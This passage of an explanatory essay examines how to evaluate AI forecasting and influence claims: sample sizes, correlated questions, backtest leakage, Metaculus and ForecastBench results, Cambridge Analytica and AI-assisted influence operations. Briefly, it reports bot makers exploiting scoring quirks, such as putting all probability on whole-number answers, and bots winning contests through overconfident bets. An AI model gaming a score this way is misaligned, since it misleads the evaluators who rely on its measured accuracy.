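| 10 points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 780 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 0.30 | 90 |

The table assumes events with even odds and a perfect system. A real system makes errors, which shrink the difference and raise the number of questions needed. An evaluator who already has some results should use the standard deviation of the observed differences. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the AI is better, not whether it is worse, can use a one-sided test, which requires about a fifth fewer questions.

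Most of the noise comes from the outcomes, because an event with a 60% chance still fails to happen 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues can avoid this noise in their simulated cities by directly scoring (p − q)², the first term in the proof above. Nobody can replay an election 1,000 times, so forecasters of real events need long records.

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared its bots with a team of professional forecasters on 93 shared questions. That was enough to show that the professionals were ahead, but even with three earlier tournaments for comparison, Metaculus couldn't tell whether the gap was changing.

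### Why linked questions count for less

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election are not, so they provide less evidence than ten questions about unrelated events.

If questions come in groups of m, and score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), 780 questions are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. The evaluator would need nearly 2,900 questions to match the power of 780 independent ones.

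Ignoring links between questions can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a test that asks language models several questions about each passage of text. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he grouped them by passage. The second figure is about three times the first, so assuming independence overstates the amount of evidence roughly ninefold. Metaculus gives linked questions less weight in its bot tournaments to correct for this.

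### Overconfident bets on one shared cause

Linked questions also let a contestant improve the odds of coming first by being overconfident, though this can happen even with a single question. In an example from *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023), a contestant believes that an event has a 50% chance and knows that her rivals have said 10% and 90%. If she honestly says 50%, one of them is certain to beat her. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best way to get a good average score, but to come first she has to beat both rivals.

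Adding questions to a contest doesn't solve this if one hidden cause affects most of them. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden toss of a fair coin determines whether a long series of later tosses will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Before the series starts, the honest forecast for each toss is a 50% chance of heads. One contestant gives this forecast, while one gambler says 67% throughout and another says 33%.

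| | Brier score if the series favours heads | Brier score if it favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 67% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says 33% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The honest contestant has the best score on average, but if the series is long enough, one of the gamblers almost always beats her. Although that gambler made only one lucky guess, their thousand tosses look like a thousand successes.

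An election can have the same effect as the secret coin. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that had to forecast American politics in 2025 without knowing who would win the 2024 presidential election. A system that reported its actual probabilities would have averaged its forecasts over both results. One that treated a Trump victory as certain would have scored very well on student loans, trade and dozens of other questions because of that one guess.

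Human contestants do this deliberately. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle. He modelled both the games he was forecasting and the entries his competitors were likely to submit, then used both models to choose his own entry. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that the incentive to exaggerate can persist in larger contests, although under some conditions forecasters will stay close to their true beliefs.

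A bot can get the same benefit without anyone intending it. If 50 bots enter a contest and some happen to lean towards each party, those that leaned towards the winner will probably top the leaderboard after the election. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems bet consistently enough for this to matter much, since language models often contradict themselves from one question to the next.

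Organisers can reduce the incentive by paying every contestant according to their score instead of giving a prize for first place. After the contest, an evaluator can rescore the winner without the questions that depended on the biggest shared cause, and can check how it did in a separate period with a different shared cause. If a bot that came first in an election year drops to the middle of the table without the election questions, it won mostly by guessing the election result.

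## Tell replays of past events from tests on open questions

A long record of good scores is evidence of foresight only if the system didn't already know what happened. Waiting for events to unfold can take months, so developers often run a backtest, in which a system "predicts" events whose outcomes the tester already knows. The tester picks a past date, gathers questions that were open then, and tries to keep all later information from the system. The tester can then score the answers immediately. In a forward-looking test, the system has to commit to its forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

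Investors routinely backtest simple rules. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* gives the example of buying companies worth less than ten times their annual earnings. The rule doesn't depend on later events, so it picks the same companies from 2016 data today as it would have in 2016. Nobody backtests a human trader, because she can't forget that Britain voted for Brexit that year. A language model has the same problem, since its training text may describe the events it is asked to predict.

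### How the answer leaks in

Sometimes a system can infer the answer to a question from the fact that the tester already knows it. Paleka and colleagues compare a backtest to a visit from a time traveller. If a traveller from 2035 knows whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that gets this question in 2025, and knows that the tester has the answer, can work out that she died, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found flaws of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

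When a program writes questions from old news articles, the answers can be even easier to guess from the questions alone. News covers what happened far more than what didn't, and strange events more than ordinary ones. One such question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in October. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers that look for shortcuts in the questions could correctly answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this dataset.

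Search engines are probably the largest source of leakage. Testers often let a system search the web but set the engine to return only pages from before the chosen date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited these date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. Google's filter let through at least one page with major leaks for 71% of questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. For DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

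They then had an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, make forecasts from these pages. Its Brier score was 0.10 with the leaky pages. With clean pages it was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. So the same model could look like an excellent forecaster or one with almost no ability, depending on which pages it was given.

Date filters fail partly because publishers update old articles without changing the date, and because an old page may carry a sidebar of current headlines. Some pages also have the wrong date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and allowed only pages from January to September 2024, one result was dated 14 January but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

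A subtler leak remains even if every page is old, because the search engine ranks pages using later data. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A system that reads those results in a backtest gets a hint about which of the city's many institutions will matter.

The model's own memory can also extend past its stated training cutoff. Developers publish the cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally said it had no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have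 been a guess, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, but the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot may still contain recent news. Those for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

Telling a model to ignore information about an outcome does not make it predict like a model that never had the information. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that this instruction left a 52% gap in Brier score between the two. People have similar trouble, as Fischhoff's students did when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't heard the outcome.

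A small amount of leakage can change the conclusion. On ForecastBench in October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model that Bastani and colleagues tested. A forecast that is certain and correct scores 0, so a system that scores 0.101 without leakage could match the superforecasters by finding the answers to one question in five.

### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

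In September 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced that language models were superhuman forecasters. Their evidence was a backtest on 177 questions from Metaculus. Their automated forecaster, built on a language model, had a Brier score of 0.0934, while the site's human crowd had 0.0952.

This margin is tiny, adding up to only about 0.32 over 177 questions. A single forecast of 60% for an event that doesn't happen adds a penalty of 0.36, so one leaked answer could have put the bot ahead. If the two forecasters' scores typically differed by about 0.10 on each question (an assumed figure), confirming a margin this small would take roughly 24,000 questions.

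The bot also scored worse than the crowd, at 0.0999, until the researchers adjusted its forecasts. They used Platt scaling, which stretches or shrinks a system's probabilities to improve their calibration. This correction is reasonable, but the researchers didn't apply it to the crowd's forecasts, which might have improved too.

Leakage was also a plausible problem, because the bot relied on Google's dates. Phan and colleagues had added a filter that discarded articles with obvious information from after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that some leaks will get through such a filter, and that even when the filter works, it can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose an article first reported that a deal was likely, and its publisher later updated it to report that the deal had collapsed. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading original, but the filter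 removes the article altogether.

The same month, Danny Halawi, who had led earlier research on AI forecasting, tried the bot on a different set of questions and found that it did not beat the crowd. His check was informal, but a result that depends on one choice of 177 questions is poor evidence of superhuman ability. Metaculus also ran its first live contest between bots and professional forecasters that quarter, and the professionals won.

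A later backtest was more careful but had some of the same weaknesses. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its researchers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but a system may read dozens of pages for each question. If it reads 50, and leaks are scattered at random, it will find at least one on 56% of questions. The real share would be lower because leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and many leaks don't reveal the answer. The researchers also ran a live test on 64 market questions, which they said was too few to tell whether their system was more or less accurate than the market.

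### What a careful backtest can still show

The best protection against search leaks is to save web pages before the event happens. FutureSearch runs its research programs while a question is still open and stores the 10,000 to 20,000 pages they find. Later versions of its forecaster can search only those pages. Its dataset Bench to the Future has about 150 questions and 1.5 million saved pages, and a newer dataset has 1,500 questions. El Lahib and colleagues also recommend using saved, dated copies of web pages if testers can't make search safer.

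Saved pages don't remove what the model learned in training, so the events must also come from the short period since that training ended. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's stated cutoff is July 2025, so a tester can ask it about New York's mayoral election that November, but not about the 2024 presidential election. Testing on older events requires an older model, which is usually a worse forecaster. The AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed getting around this by training a model only on text from before 2020 and seeing whether it can predict events such as the pandemic.

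Within these limits, a backtest is a good way to compare versions of a system, because the developer gets results on hundreds of questions without waiting several months. The company Mantic chooses between designs this way, and its bot came fourth out of 173 in a live Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, though bots whose makers never backtest have also done well. But leaks can distort even these comparisons. A version that searches more will find more leaked answers, so the developer may conclude that searching more makes it a better forecaster. And a developer who tries 200 versions on the same 150 questions will tend to pick one that was lucky.

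FutureSearch itself advises customers not to trust a benchmark's accuracy figure, however well designed the benchmark is. It also offers a live record. On 5 August 2025 its AI forecast the revenue, margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. An imaginary portfolio that bought the most undervalued companies and bet against the most overvalued ones had returned 26.6% by May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the index.

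The portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which compares its return with how much it fluctuated, was 3.1. Over nine months, that is about 2.7 standard errors above zero, so a single portfolio would rarely do this well by luck. An evaluator should still ask how many portfolios the company tried, and whether its rules for choosing companies were fixed in August 2025. If it chose the rules later, the portfolio was a backtest, even though the forecasts were forward-looking.

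### How FutureEval works

Metaculus's FutureEval is probably the most informative forward-looking comparison between bots and top human forecasters. Its spring 2026 tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The questions were about events in the following weeks and months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed 90 minutes later, which made it hard for a bot's owner to step in by hand.

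Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their past accuracy, answered 100 of these questions, 99 of which counted. Metaculus picked the questions largely at random from those it was about to give the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of those three days and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

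Metaculus then had to decide which bots should represent AI. If it had picked the ten with the best scores on the 99 shared questions, the team would have included some that were just lucky. A typical leading bot's average score over that many questions had a standard error of about four points. If all 173 bots were equally good and their luck was independent, the ten luckiest would look about eight points better than average. The real effect would be smaller, because many bots use the same models and so make the same mistakes, but it could easily distort the result of a close contest.

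Metaculus avoided this by ranking the bots only on the questions that the professionals did not answer. A bot that had been lucky on those questions was no more likely than the others to be lucky on the questions both groups answered. An evaluator can do the same with any group of systems by choosing the best system on one set of questions and judging it on another.

For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score on a question was

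100 × ln(b/h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability that the humans gave. (Numeric questions use a similar comparison.) The score is 0 if the teams agree and negative if the humans did better. If the humans gave 80% to something that happened and the bots gave 79%, the bots score −1.3. If the bots gave 65%, they score −21.

### The results from 2024 to 2026

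The first five results in this table come from Metaculus, and the sixth comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each average into a single yes-or-no forecast.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Equivalent bot forecast where the professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73.2% |
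| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) | 79.8% |

The first four seasons show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the true score could have been about −15 throughout. The score then rose by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026. That is about four standard errors, much too large to be noise.

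Better models are part of the explanation. All of the top ten outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.2 or a later model. The software around the model also seems to have become more important. In mid-2025 a simple Metaculus bot running OpenAI's o3 with one fixed prompt came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best of these simple bots came 18th.

The professionals were ahead in spring 2026 by 1.25 points, but the interval includes zero, so they may not really have been better. The interval also shows how many questions it would take to find out. Its half-width of 3.62 points over 99 questions implies that the score varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 requires

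7.84 × (18.2/1.25)² ≈ 1,650 questions

That is nearly 17 times as many shared questions as this tournament had. Confirming a gap of 0.26, the professionals' lead in summer, would take about 38,000 questions. But few users would care about differences this small, because forecasts of 79% and 80% will nearly always lead to the same decision.

The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equal, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The implied interval is wider than the spring one and would allow either team to be ahead by about six points, so the result doesn't prove that they are equal. Wilson also finds no clear change between spring and summer (p = 0.784), so the move from −1.25 to −0.26 isn't good evidence that the bots caught up further.

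The average score is a better guide than the number of questions won, because a forecaster can win most questions and still be worse. In the spring, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin flip, but the bots' wins were often larger. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 97%. The overconfident forecaster wins nine times out of ten, by 7.5 points each time, but loses by 120 points the tenth time and is behind on average.

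The professionals also did better as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot on the shared questions, but in summer only four did. The two teams still nearly tied, probably because the professionals could read each other's forecasts, so each forecast already reflected the group's opinion and combining ten of them added little. The bots worked separately and had more to gain from being combined. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots makes a team worse again, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

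A few features of the contest slightly favour the bots. Metaculus's system rejects the very worst numeric forecasts, so they don't lower the bots' scores, although the website stops people from making such forecasts too. Some bot makers noticed that certain answers, such as the number of aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, had to be whole numbers, so they put all their probability on those. This raised their scores without any foresight about Airbus. People have to draw their forecasts on a screen and can't easily do this. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

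### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The summer's best-known result came from a different contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on the same leaderboard each season. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus's forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer and a 95% chance of winning before 2030, as of the start of July.

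The win was therefore a mild surprise. The Metaculus forecasters had given it a 15% chance, and events with that chance happen about one time in seven. Someone who had said 50% gains a likelihood ratio of only 3.3 to 1 over them. By late summer, a bot win was much less surprising. On 20 August, the bot laertes was in first place, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places. If those ten were equally good, a bot had a 50% chance of finishing first.

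First place is also weak evidence of the winner's skill, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and many entrants (1,130 people in spring 2026). When laertes led, it had 661 points and the second-placed forecaster, a human, had 621. A single question can produce a gap of 40 points on Metaculus's logarithmic scale, if one forecaster gives 90% to what happens and the other gives 60%. The rankings also change a lot from one season to the next. Astral Codex Ten found that only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

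De Neufville calls such results closer to exhibitions than to stringent head-to-head tests. He works with Preseen, so his caution goes against his own interest. The five bots in the top ten are stronger evidence than the one in first place, because putting five there would take more luck. But those five are the best of however many bots entered, not a team chosen beforehand like the one Metaculus picks for FutureEval.

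### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't rule out equality, which is weaker than showing that the systems and superforecasters are equal. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction markets, the first time a named system had done so.

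The main weakness is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems answer new questions, so the institute has to estimate how well the superforecasters would have done on them. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison. FutureEval doesn't have this problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same week.

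Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are easy to answer from databases. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the argument, but the objection is fair. AI can look up temperature records quickly and well, but that is a poor test of how well it would judge an unfamiliar political crisis. Good Judgment also raises the problem of bots copying market prices.

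Still, progress on ForecastBench has been quick. In results published in October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected parity around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. They also recalled that Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. Cowen's estimate now looks much more accurate.

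### How close AI is to the best human forecasters

By December 2026, the best bots were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The bot team's average score across FutureEval's spring and summer results, with more weight on the more precise one, was about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This is about how well the bots would do if they gave a probability between 77% and 82% where the professionals gave 80%. The best individual professionals may still be slightly ahead of the best individual bots, but their lead shrank over the summer.

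De Neufville, a forecaster himself, says that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. The contests therefore don't show how bots compare with people working without AI, who would presumably do worse. They also provide little evidence about forecasts of events many years away, because nobody can score those forecasts yet.

Parity between bots and professional forecasters doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. They think human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If they are right, the bots' scores should level off at about the same point as the professionals'. Astral Codex Ten predicted in July that we would have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

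These results make some after-the-fact claims more plausible than others before an evaluator checks the details, and much depends on the date of the forecast. It is plausible that a leading bot forecast events in 2026 as well as a top professional. The same claim about early 2025 deserves much more doubt, because even the ten best bots together were then well behind the professionals. None of these contests gives much support to a claim that an AI foresaw something professionals and markets both missed, so that claim still needs its own record of dated forecasts on questions that were open at the time.

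## Ask what people would have done without the AI

Forecasting contests can't test an influence claim, because a system could win all of them without changing what anybody did. An evaluator can test a claim that an AI system swung an election by splitting it into five steps: the campaign sent the message, people saw it, some of them changed their minds, they acted differently as a result, and their actions altered the outcome. Each step needs its own evidence, and people who make influence claims often have good evidence only for the first two.

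### From the message to the result

In a hypothetical election, a candidate wins by 12,000 votes. Her campaign used an AI system to write a personal message to each of 500,000 voters, and a consultant says the messages won her the election.

| Link | In the invented election | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign sent the message | To 500,000 voters | Delivery records or invoices |
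| People saw it | 200,000 did | Records of who opened it, or a survey |
| They changed their minds | 3,000 moved from her opponent to her | A comparison with similar voters who, by chance, got no message |
| They acted | 2,000 voted for her, and the other 1,000 changed back | The same comparison, using votes instead of opinions |
| The result changed | It didn't, because her lead grew by only 4,000 | The margin of victory |

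Each of the 2,000 counts twice, because her opponent lost a vote and she gained one. The change in her lead is

people reached × effect per person reached × 2

or 200,000 × 0.01 × 2, which is 4,000. She would have won by 8,000 without the messages. To have decided the election, they would have had to switch at least 12,000/(2 × 200,000), or 3%, of the people who saw them. An evaluator can compare that 3% with the effects found in randomised experiments before learning anything else about the campaign. If the messages worked by getting her supporters to vote when they would have stayed at home, each success would add only one vote, and the figure would be 6%.

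The size of the effect and the number of people it is multiplied by have to describe the same group. The 1% effect is for people who saw the message. A consultant who applies it to all 500,000 recipients will calculate a gain of 5,000, which is two and a half times the correct figure, because the average effect over everyone the campaign tried to reach (the intention-to-treat effect) is only 0.4%.

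The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes a six-figure advertising campaign in the Texas Senate race that featured a deepfake, or realistic AI imitation, of the Democrat James Talarico singing in a dress. The spending is evidence that somebody paid to run the advertisement, but not that any Texan voted differently because of it.

In a very close election, the last link, from changed votes to a changed result, is easy to establish. Trump won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016 by about 78,000 votes in total, and Clinton would have become president if she had won all three. Some 39,000 switched votes in the right places would have been enough, or about one voter in 360 across those states. The small effects of advertisements are therefore not enough reason to dismiss Cambridge Analytica's boast. But anything else that moved one voter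 in 360 was equally decisive, which could include the Comey letter, a debate or a decision about where to hold rallies. Because many people can truthfully claim to have decided the same close election, the claim is less impressive than it sounds.

### Other reasons the numbers might look good

Suppose the consultant also reports that 60% of the people who got the message voted for the candidate, compared with 48% of those who didn't get it. Campaigns usually write to people who seem likely to support them, so most or all of this gap may have existed before the message went out. Advertising platforms can create the same problem without anyone asking them to target likely supporters, because their software tends to show each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond.

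Cause and effect may also run the other way. People may spend an hour with a candidate's chatbot because they have already decided to vote for her. A campaign may send more messages to towns where its polls are already rising, and then find that the towns with the most messages had the biggest rises.

Her television advertisements, a scandal about her opponent, or other campaigning or news from the same week could also explain a rise in her polls. Similarly, the Comey letter might explain the late swing to Trump.

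Regression to the mean is easier to miss. An unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because part of the bad result was bad luck. Suppose a candidate's true support is exactly 50% in each of 100 districts, and a pollster surveys 500 people in each. The ten worst polls will put her at about 46% on average, by chance. If her campaign then sends its chatbot to those ten districts and polls them again, she will average about 50% even if nobody used the chatbot, and it will seem to have gained her four points.

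The campaign could have avoided all these problems by withholding the message from a random tenth of its list. It would have lost few votes by doing so, since an effect of 0.4% on 50,000 people is only 200 switched votes. The result might still have been unclear. Even if the campaign learned how everyone on the list had voted, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, so an effect of 0.4 points would be hard to distinguish from zero. Votes are secret, so in practice the campaign would have to rely on surveys, which are noisier.

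If nobody deliberately withheld the message, an evaluator can look for an accident that kept some people from receiving it. For example, a server may have failed halfway through sending the message to a randomly ordered list of people.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica claimed in its marketing material to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The ICO examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and thought this may have been an exaggeration. It listed some of the datasets the firm held in September 2015. A person who appeared in all of the listed datasets would have had roughly 4,100 data points, and the largest source, which supplied 3,000 of these, covered only 100 million people.

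The ICO also reconstructed how the firm used its best-known data. About 300,000 Facebook users had installed a personality quiz made by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that it gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan predicted people's personality traits from the pages they had "liked". He and the firm linked this information to about 30 million American voters by matching names, dates of birth and locations. Cambridge Analytica then predicted other traits, such as partisanship, and grouped similar voters so that a campaign could target them with advertisements.

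Most of this used free, widely available software, and the ICO found no sign of special technology. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff also expressed doubts about the predictions in internal messages.

The evidence is weak even on whether the data was used. The ICO understood that the firm's profiling had informed some Facebook advertisements, but it couldn't determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. It did not try to measure whether the advertisements changed votes. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) points out that the ICO's letter was limited in scope and answered questions from MPs, and complains that the press widely misreported it. Anyone who cites the letter as proof that Cambridge Analytica had no effect is therefore also overclaiming.

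Researchers disagree about how well personality targeting works. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements matched to people's personalities led to up to 50% more purchases than other versions. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had helped choose who saw each version, so the audiences may have differed to begin with. The advertisements were for beauty products, and changing someone's vote for president is probably harder than changing which beauty products they buy.

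Before working for Trump, Cambridge Analytica also worked for his rival Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination to him. One win and one loss aren't enough to show how much the firm contributed to either, but in its announcement after the election, the firm invited people to count only the win.

### AI in the 2024 elections

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated disinformation had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. It gave two main reasons. There was little such material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, which limited its reach, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with their message, so there were fewer minds to change.

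Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections that WIRED magazine had collected, and judged that 39 were not meant to deceive. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

Their estimate matters because people might have sent a similar message without AI. If a campaign would otherwise have hired an actor, the AI is responsible only for the difference between its version and the actor's. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, reports that the man who made the recording needed only 20 minutes and $1. A human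 impersonator would have cost more, but the calls would have been much the same. Biden won the primary, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the calls had much effect, since they would work only on people who believed that the president was phoning them personally.

This argument is weaker for chatbots. A campaign can hire one actor to record one message, but it can't easily hire enough people to hold a separate conversation with each of a million voters. Few of the 2024 cases involved this kind of one-to-one persuasion, so they are a poor guide to what it can do.

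A lack of evidence that AI content changed votes is also less informative when researchers can't see who saw what. Sam Stockwell, the lead author of the Turing Institute's work, said in UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) that researchers urgently needed better access to social media data. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social issues made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated, but that figure leaves out any fakes they missed. The evidence is still enough to reject the claim that deepfakes transformed the 2024 elections, but not to rule out small effects in particular races.

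One explanation for the quiet year is also an untested claim about influence. Daniel Schiff, a professor of technology policy, told Tuquero that new laws and the platforms' precautions appeared to have worked. He may be right, but nobody knows how many harmful deepfakes there would have been without them. There might have been few anyway, since older and simpler methods of misleading voters were working well.

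### The Russian and Iranian operations of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two covert campaigns that had used ChatGPT. One was a Russian operation in Latin America, aimed mostly at damaging Ukraine's reputation there. The other was Iranian and placed articles under the names of invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 and the Iranian articles 4 on a six-point scale of impact. Most campaigns it had exposed scored 1 or 2.

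These ratings mainly describe how far a message spread. A 1 means the message stayed within a single community or platform, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Only a 6 requires a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence. An operation can therefore score 5 without evidence that a member of the public changed their mind.

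The evidence of reach is fairly strong. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a fake recording that the Russian group released in May, during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued an official denial, so the rumour had at least reached officials and worried them, but the denial does not show whether residents changed their behaviour. An evaluator could check whether sales of bottled water rose more in La Paz than in other Bolivian cities with protests.

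Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian group placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. But a follower may never see a particular article. OpenAI could count reactions to the group's social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

The best candidate for changed behaviour comes from Peru. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, recounts that the Russian group posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The group reported to its superiors that some schools had done so and sent back photographs. If this is true, it is unusually clear that the schools would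 not have held the events unprompted, because they had little reason to.

However, the evidence that the events took place comes mostly from the group itself. OpenAI confirmed only that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's warning that the group's claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", because the group had taken credit for events it had nothing to do with. The operators had a motive to exaggerate their impact to their superiors, much as Cambridge Analytica had with its clients.

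Even if the schools did hold the events, AI may have contributed little. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They could probably have emailed the schools without it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

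### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can come true because somebody made it. In an invented example, an AI system publishes the chance that each of a group of similar small banks will fail within a month. Without any forecast, 2% of them would fail. But customers who see a worrying forecast withdraw their money, so if the system publishes a probability of f, the share that fails is

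0.02 + 0.9f

If the system publishes a forecast of 20%, then 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 20% of the banks fail. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet the system caused nine-tenths of the failures it predicted.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that forecasts like this can exist quite generally. They proved that at least one public forecast will still be correct if people's reactions change gradually as the forecast changes. Some people had thought this was impossible for social events, because people would react to any public forecast and so make it wrong. In the bank example, a forecast of 0% is too low, because 2% of banks then fail, and a forecast of 100% is too high, because only 92% do. Some forecast between them must be exactly right.

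A developer can arrive at that forecast without noticing the system's influence. Suppose she publishes a forecast that 2% of banks will fail, and 3.8% do. She updates the system and publishes 3.8%, and 5.4% fail. If she continues, the forecasts approach 20% and the gap between forecast and result shrinks every time, so she may well conclude that the system is learning about banks. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, proves that repeated retraining settles in this way if, among other conditions, people don't react too strongly to the model.

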